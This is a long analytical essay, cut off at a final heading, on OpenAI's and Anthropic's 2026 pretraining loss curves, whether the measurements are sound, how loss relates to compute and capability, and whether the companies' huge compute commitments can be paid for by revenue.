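On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's pretraining losses from GPT-3.5 onwards as part of a proposal for common limits on AI development. He calls the loss by another name, log-perplexity. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is equivalent to building a predictor. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about log₂(1/p) bits. Storing OpenAI's code this way would take about 1.43 bits per token with GPT-3.5 and about 1.10 with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in 2026.

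机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' charts, gives more exact values for the later models. The right-hand column below converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40.3% |
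| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

Pachocki associates three of these loss levels with new abilities. At 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91, GPT-4 could use written-out reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Below 0.8, he reports "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another.

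He also admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after seeing both. Pachocki expects further surprises between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Because this forecast names no ability, no experiment could refute it by the standard that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin set for claims about emergence.

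The abilities also depend on more than the loss. Pachocki thinks reinforcement learning and other later training draw out abilities that the model already gained in pretraining. His figures are not enough to establish how far this is true, because the mathematics and cybersecurity results came from models that had been through both pretraining and later training.

### The faster fall since February 2026

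Two days after OpenAI published its chart, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined how quickly the loss had fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the chart, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心's summary of the analysis, a speed-up of 4 to 10 times is plausible.

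OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.032 above the level at which Pachocki expects new abilities. How soon OpenAI would reach that level depends on which trend a forecaster extends. It would take about two and a half months at the recent rate, which is based on nine months of models, or nearly a year and a half at the earlier rate.

In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI systems doing some of the research.

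gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, argues that ordinary catching-up could account for most of it. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and then used computing power that it had already built, the loss would drop sharply for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research. The comment criticises METR for leaving this out, though its author doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

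OpenAI's figures support part of this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-5.5, from 2026, only about matched GPT-4.5's loss.

This also means that the slow part of METR's line partly reflects OpenAI's choice of which models to release. During 2025, OpenAI released models with a higher loss than GPT-4.5 because they were cheaper to run and reinforcement learning made them more useful. From GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.066 a year, which is three times METR's earlier rate but less than half the later one. The acceleration remains with this starting point but looks much less sudden.

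### How big the new models are

Commentators described both Spud and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as larger than the models before them. The companies' own statements reveal less about size. Brockman's remark about Spud was about research progress, and OpenAI credits compute in a footnote without saying how much went into any one model. Gw's estimate of the training schedule is an outsider's inference. Gw assumes five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, compares this with outsiders' estimates of three or four months for the largest runs, and concludes that a few overlapping increases in scale would fit.

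Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the models below this threshold included some that advanced the frontier. Because the statement covers only "most" models, we can't tell whether Mythos Preview was below the threshold.

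This limit is only about 2.6 times what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so if Karpathy's factor of ten is right, the limit is also probably below what OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. Anthropic therefore improved on the models of 2025 in several cases without an unusually large training run. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain.

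### Whether the measurements are sound

Toby Ord, who had questioned the charts published with o1, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of how the company measured it. He was concerned that OpenAI used code as the test text, because recent models train on more code. A developer that shifts some training from web pages to code will lower its model's loss on code, even if the model gets no better at predicting other text.

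In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much the choice of text matters. He measured the loss of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly changed his main result. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but the study included none of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

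A change in token vocabulary could also distort the curve. GPT-4o's vocabulary is about twice as large as the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens that are each harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay almost the same even when the model predicts the text better. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this.

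Suppose the old vocabulary splits a file into 250 tokens and the new one splits it into 235.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total for the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 250 | 0.910 | 227.5 nats |
| New model, no better at prediction | 235 | 0.968 | 227.5 nats |
| New model, somewhat better | 235 | 0.904 | 212.4 nats |

In the last row, the loss per token has fallen by less than 1 per cent, although the total loss has fallen by almost 7 per cent. If uncorrected, such a change in vocabulary would have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making METR's earlier line too flat. It could not by itself explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the vocabulary again and this time made the tokens shorter. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting his losses so that they do not depend on the vocabulary.

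OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Because every model is scored on the same text, an unusually difficult file raises all the losses and affects the differences between models less. The greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code is a poor guide to programming in general, and a worse one to language. Mowshowitz doubts that any of this produced the overall shape of the curve. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it is much less certain that the rate increased sevenfold.

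### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own models' losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who wrote the article, was first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it alone as the basis for a limit.

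The table also includes scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. 机器之心 reports both sets of figures.

| Model | Year | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 0.250 | |
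| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November | 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because the companies use different test text and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

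Both curves level off in 2024 and are clearly lower by late 2026, but Anthropic's shows less sign of a sudden acceleration. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If the end point is the unreleased November model instead, the recent rate doubles to about 0.043. METR's sevenfold figure for OpenAI left out the unreleased model, so 0.022 is the closer comparison.

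The comparison is crude because it uses only end points, so it would miss a steep fall shortly before Mythos Preview. 机器之心 itself describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. Even so, an industry-wide acceleration should have appeared at both companies, and the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic is weaker. That fits the view that OpenAI was partly making up for earlier slow progress.

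### Compute is missing from both charts

The horizontal axis of each chart shows time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining still brings improvement, but would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis. Without the FLOP figures, nobody outside the companies can check the results against a scaling law. Loss could fall over time because of more compute, better methods, or training data that more closely resembles the test text.

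If Karpathy is right that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, the larger run lowered the loss by roughly as much as a scaling law would predict. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, a fall of 3.7 per cent, and Hoffmann's original formula gives a fall of 4 per cent for a tenfold increase over Chinchilla's compute. This makes it hard to argue that the scaling law had stopped holding. But the agreement may be partly luck, because Hoffmann's constants describe web text and much smaller models, and OpenAI had improved its methods in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

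The formula's other predictions fit OpenAI's figures less well. In the formula, ten times the compute removes 29 per cent of the reducible loss. If that held for OpenAI's code, a fall of 0.034 would imply that GPT-4 had a reducible loss of about 0.12 and that the floor was about 0.79. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is already below that. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI does not know where the floor is. He expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach it, with each small gain representing a larger leap in intelligence.

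Compute alone cannot explain the fall in loss from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 in 2026. If each further tenfold increase in compute had again lowered the loss by 0.034, that fall would have required more than 2,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, and more still if the curve flattens as scaling laws predict. OpenAI could not have bought that much in 21 months. Most of the fall must have come from better methods, different data or some flaw in the measurements.

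Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress supports this. According to a summary by 机器之心, he says algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's capability than its pretraining loss. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data all need it.

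The best evidence in these figures that a larger pretrained model helps comes from two Anthropic models of the same generation, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic post-trained them at the same time, but Fable 5.2 started from the larger pretrained model. It has a lower loss (0.237 compared with 0.243) and scores 2 points higher on the capability index. Anthropic has not published either model's size, so we cannot work out how much extra compute the 2-point gain required.

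### Lower loss and better performance

OpenAI's models show most clearly that loss and capability can move separately. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives their scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised the index by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in the loss. GPT-4.5, which like GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. According to Ivanov, frontier models have recently gained 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's own index, and at that pace a 10-point gain would take about seven months. GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because o1 had already gained more by a cheaper method.

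The gain in capability that accompanies a given drop in loss also varies among one company's recent models, so the loss alone could not have predicted their scores. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's index rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by 4.8 points while the loss fell by 0.011. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower.

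Ivanov tried to separate the two influences statistically. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and fitted

capability index = a + b × loss before post-training + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly rise in capability among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, with a range of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of that progress (52 per cent) therefore came without any fall in loss, through improvements such as better reinforcement learning.

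With 19 models and two explanatory variables, the formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the index, but this is only a correlation. Developers with better pretraining may also be better at post-training, in which case some of the loss's apparent effect would come from post-training. Ivanov doesn't claim that the same split applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT.

At OpenAI, loss and capability did not start improving faster at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the speed-up it found in three of four measures to reasoning models. When OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in the index.

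The evidence from Anthropic is more ambiguous. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread, reports that Anthropic's capability scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. It suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI and caused this speedup. But better pretraining arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

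### What each side got right

Marcus was right that GPT-4.5 offered a poor return, and that a pattern in past models may not hold for the next one. For almost two years after he declared diminishing returns, OpenAI's progress came mostly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But his conclusion was too strong as a claim about pretraining, because GPT-4.5 did improve on its predecessor, and by November 2026 both companies had models with a much lower loss.

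Sutskever's claim has held up better than the slogan others made of it. He said that one kind of pretraining would end, and the 2026 figures are compatible with that, since most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than a bigger model and more web pages. He gave the shortage of text as the reason, but neither company's data show whether text was the constraint, and OpenAI's pretraining trouble may have had more to do with its own engineering.

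Neither result settles LeCun's argument. The models solved mathematical problems that many people had not expected language models to solve, but they did so after extensive reinforcement learning, and mathematics is very different from the physical understanding he considers essential.

The defenders of pretraining were right that it still worked. Raschka had said so throughout 2025, when most attention was on reinforcement learning. Pachocki's case for using loss to predict future abilities is also stronger than it would have been a year earlier, because the models with the lowest losses are now among the most capable. But the defenders have much more evidence for better pretraining, which includes new methods and data, than for larger pretraining. A company considering a run with ten times the compute still cannot tell from these charts how much of the recent improvement the extra money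 would buy.

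## OpenAI and Anthropic: buying data centres on the strength of the curve

OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed to spend many times their annual revenue on computing capacity. Anthropic's commitments come to about $900 billion, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Suppliers have yet to build much of this capacity. A model with a lower loss helps to pay for the capacity only if customers spend more on that model, so both companies are relying on better performance to raise revenue.

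### Altman's case for spending more every year

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case for investment in a short February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources brings the same gain. He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He also claimed that as intelligence rises in equal steps, its value to society grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future" (quoted in AI for Less Suffering).

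The argument depends on how much more valuable each step is than the last. If every tenfold increase in resources, C, multiplies the model's value by b, then value grows in proportion to C^(log₁₀ b). Value keeps up with cost only if b is at least 10. The table compares two fixed multipliers with one that grows from step to step, as Altman's claim requires. All the numbers are invented.

| Resources | Value, tripling at each step | Value, ten times at each step | Value, with multipliers of 3, 10, 30 and 100 |
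|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 9 | 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 81 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

In the last column, value eventually exceeds cost by a wide margin, but only after three steps with a worse return than at the start. Investors would have to pay for those steps before knowing whether the later multipliers were real.

Altman supports his claim about prices by saying that the price per token fell 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's list prices at launch, which fell only sixfold, from $30 to $5 per million input tokens, although some smaller models did become 150 times cheaper than GPT-4. He gives no measurement for his claim about value, even though the case for ever-larger investment depends most on that claim.

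Toby Ord drew a gloomier conclusion from the same curve in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He argues that people mistake an accurate scaling law for one that describes a good return. In Kaplan's fit, loss falls as C^−0.05, so halving it takes about a million times (2^20) the compute. The compute required rises with the twentieth power of the accuracy, which computer scientists would normally consider very inefficient. The paradox is that models still improved impressively.

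The factor of a million comes from a formula that sets no minimum loss. The factor of a hundred for halving the reducible loss in Hoffmann's formula is much smaller, but still expensive for a company whose last model cost a billion dollars. Ord and Altman largely agree on this, since a logarithm also means that each equal gain costs ten times more than the last, but they disagree about whether the value of a gain rises as fast as its price.

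### Compute and revenue at OpenAI

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), gave investors something closer to evidence by presenting the company's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, alongside its revenue. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* gives the figures and notes that the revenue is an annualised run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

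| Year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, Friar firmly believes the company would have grown faster with more compute. She may be right about those years, because a company with more customers than it can serve earns more revenue almost as soon as it adds capacity.

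The table can't establish this, though, because it has only three rows, and any two quantities that triple every year keep the same ratio. Rising revenue could also be driving the growth in compute, since it persuades investors to pay for more. Or something else, such as the popularity of ChatGPT, could be driving both. OpenAI also uses part of its capacity for research, which brings in no revenue in the year the company pays for it. Better evidence would be a change in sales that matched capacity arriving early or late for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a construction accident.

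Anthropic's accounts make a fixed ratio of revenue to compute spending look unlikely. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, and demand then surged while its compute supply stayed roughly as planned.

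The ratio has since fallen. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, of which about $9.8 billion fell in the third quarter. Anthropic therefore took in roughly $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute that quarter. Compute spending grew by about 75 per cent from the previous quarter, while revenue grew by 47 per cent.

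### What the two companies have promised to pay

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. In the version it filed on 2 November, it reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a later total of $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Agreements without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

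Earlier press estimates ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion. They differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts, and partly because some totals mix firm minimums with spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains.

| | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
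| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | −$0.69 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, so auditors should have checked the first two rows. The figures for 2026 are unaudited, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of that is an accounting charge that has little to do with the business. The charge arose because Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that they can exchange for shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did.

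Less is known about OpenAI, which has put off its own listing until 2027 and publishes no accounts. In November 2025, Altman said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. Neither figure is audited, and the two may not cover the same spending.

The investment research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, with an annualised run rate of $40 billion in July. Four quarters at the second quarter's level would total only about $27 billion. Sales may have jumped in July, but the gap is also a reason to treat run rates with caution.

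Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day 17 per cent above that price, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic's first results as a listed company will cover the last quarter of 2026, so the prospectus remains the best evidence of how its spending is working out.

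### Ordering capacity before the demand exists

A company that wants a data centre in two years has to order it now, so it has to forecast what its models will be able to do then and how much customers will pay for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the difficulty in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and had reached about $10 billion annualised at the start of 2026. Amodei asked what would happen if the company bought compute assuming that growth would continue.

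| Growth per year | Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Fivefold | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Threefold | $30 billion | $90 billion |

Amodei said that if he bought a trillion dollars of compute a year for the end of 2027 and revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. If tenfold growth came a year late, the company would have a tenth of the revenue it had planned for. He was very confident about how capable the models would become, but much less confident about how quickly businesses would adopt them. Anthropic therefore bought less compute than its most optimistic forecast implied, accepting that it might have to turn customers away.

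Suppose each dollar spent on capacity brings in $2 if customers use it and nothing if they don't. Each dollar spent on idle capacity then loses $1, and each dollar not spent on capacity that customers would have used forgoes $1 of profit. A company that cared only about its average profit would order enough capacity that demand was as likely to exceed it as to fall short. But a company that wants to survive orders less, because far too much capacity can put the company out of business, while too little slows its growth.

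Anthropic's third quarter shows the cost of ordering too little compute. The company rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and named this as a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. The other reason was a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

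Long contracts are cheaper, but most are hard to leave. The table shows the four largest contracts with named suppliers, mostly as Tom's Hardware lists them.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion in rent | five-year leases | Only if there is a default |
| Google | at least $121 billion | to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
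| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic's contracts guaranteed it about $10.8 billion of future revenue. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would pass some of the risk to them.

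About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is roughly a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares, so it can survive one bad year.

The later years are harder to pay for. If half of the total is due by the end of 2030, about $380 billion remains for the 39 months after the first year, or $117 billion a year. To keep earning $1.70 for each dollar it spends on compute, Anthropic would then need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its recent pace. Revenue would reach that level in less than nine months if it kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, but would take almost three years at 10 per cent a quarter.

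### What one gigawatt has to earn

The same question can be asked of a single data centre. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Take the lower figure, and suppose that the equipment is useful for five years and that the owner wants a return of 10 per cent a year. The yearly income needed, counted at the end of each year, is

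50 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−5) = $13.2 billion

or about 26 per cent of the price. This agrees with Amodei's estimate in the Patel interview that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. It leaves out electricity, which at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $0.6 billion, and all the developer's other costs.

Delay raises the required income by an amount that depends on how fast the chips lose their value.

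| What happens | Yearly income needed |
|---|---|
| Income starts on time and lasts five years | $13.2 billion |
| Income starts a year late but still lasts five years | $14.5 billion |
| Income starts a year late, and the chips are obsolete on the original date | $17.4 billion |
| Income starts on time but falls by 20 per cent a year | $18.8 billion in the first year |

In the third row, the equipment earns income for four years instead of five, so the owner needs 32 per cent more each year to earn a 10 per cent return. At $13.2 billion a year, the return would drop to about 1.5 per cent. A company that had borrowed at 8 per cent would be losing heavily, even though the expected number of customers had arrived only a year late.

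OpenAI's revenue is roughly $10.5 billion per gigawatt, less than the $13.2 billion that a new gigawatt has to earn. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI rents most of its capacity, some of it is older and cheaper, and companies don't all measure a gigawatt the same way. But if revenue per gigawatt were as constant as Friar's figures suggest, building another gigawatt at Huang's price would lose money. OpenAI's plans make sense only if each gigawatt earns more in future than it did from 2023 to 2025, whether through better models, higher prices or more efficient use of the chips.

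### What customers gain from a better model

Few studies have measured how a model's value changes with its scale. The most direct evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a paper by the Yale economist Ali Merali. In his experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with the help of language models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model, translators finished 12.3 per cent faster, received better grades for quality and earned 16.1 per cent more per minute, including bonuses. Less skilled translators gained the most.

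By this measure, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value of an hour's work by about 1.16, far less than the tenfold rise in Altman's argument. Each further tenfold increase also saves fewer minutes. A task that takes an hour with one model would take 52.6 minutes with a model trained on ten times the compute, 46.1 with a hundred times and 40.5 with a thousand times, so the three increases save 7.4, 6.5 and 5.7 minutes.

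A small percentage saving can justify a lot of spending if enough people benefit. Suppose that workers who together earn $1 trillion a year use a model that costs $10 billion a year, and that the 12.3 per cent saving applies to all of them.

| Increase in yearly spending on the model | Extra cost | Extra saving in labour |
|---|---|---|
| From $10 billion to $100 billion | $90 billion | $123 billion |
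| From $100 billion to $1,000 billion | $900 billion | $108 billion |

Only the first increase is worthwhile for society. Evidence like Merali's suggests that scaling pays until the cost of the next step approaches the size of the market, and then stops paying quite abruptly.

In a second experiment, from December 2025, Merali had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers work with one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by 8 per cent. He attributed 56 per cent of that gain to more compute and 44 per cent to better algorithms. The gains were smaller on tasks where the model had to use software tools over several steps.

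Both experiments measured how much a model helps a person who stays in charge of the job. Altman's claim is about models that eventually do whole jobs alone or make discoveries. A model good enough to work unsupervised could be worth far more than one that is almost good enough, and the ten-step task described earlier shows how that could happen. Merali's results therefore don't refute Altman, but they give no sign of a multiplier that grows with scale.

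Even when a better model is worth a lot to customers, its developer may not be able to charge much for it. The price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al.) attributes about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. A developer that earns $1 billion this year from work at a certain level of difficulty will need customers to do five to ten times as much of that work next year to earn the same amount.

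So far, Anthropic's customers have increased their use by more than enough to make up for lower prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use and other changes must have added about $6 billion. This supports Altman's claim that lower prices lead to much more use, at least while most businesses are finding out what the models are good for.

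### How long a lead lasts

A developer can charge a high price for a capability only while rivals lack it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that the scaling law will shorten such leads. As models approach the minimum loss the law predicts, each increase in compute lowers their loss by less, so a company's advantage eventually shrinks even if it outspends its rivals by a growing factor.

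For example, suppose two developers start with a model like Chinchilla, whose reducible loss was 0.247 under Hoffmann's original formula. In each period, the leader increases its compute tenfold and the follower by a factor of 3.16. Under the formula, every tenfold increase removes about 29 per cent of the reducible loss.

| Periods | Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Gap |
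|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0.047 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.027 |

The gap widens for four periods and then closes, although the scaling law holds throughout and the leader spends more and more relative to the follower.

The argument holds only if a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness, and OpenAI's Pachocki expects small gaps near the floor to make a large difference. A developer would also have to increase its compute ten-thousandfold before the gap in this example began to narrow, which is far beyond any investment that OpenAI or Anthropic has announced. Until then, the calculation favours the company that spends more.

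Other developers catch up sooner for reasons mostly unrelated to the floor. Better algorithms spread between companies, and companies can train their models on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint suggests that these customers probably include other AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's responses, which would help them catch up with Anthropic.

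Epoch AI estimated in 2025 and 2026 that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by three to four months. This average can understate the lead in real work if developers of open-weight models concentrate on benchmarks. But if it is about right, developers of closed models have little time to recover the cost of a new one. A developer that spends $2 billion on a training run and leads for four months has to earn $500 million a month above its running costs to recover that money before anyone can download a comparable model. With a lead of a year, it would need $167 million a month.

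A data centre keeps its value when a rival catches up with one model. Its owner can use it to train the next model, or to serve customers who prefer the company for its reliability or because their software already works with it. So a short lead reduces the return on a single training run more than the return on the data centre. But the chips earn a high return only if the developer keeps producing better models, and each of those also costs money.

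Anthropic's slower third quarter suggests that customers pay attention to who is ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, but also mentions seasonal effects and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data. He expected growth to recover after Claude Opus 5.5, which he considered clearly the best model available. If he is right, being ahead is worth billions of dollars a quarter, but the advantage can disappear within months. Revenue would then depend on how a model compares with its rivals, and a scaling law predicts only how much it improves on its predecessors. If every company scales up at the same rate, none will gain on the others, even if all their models improve exactly as predicted.

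### The reply from revenue growth

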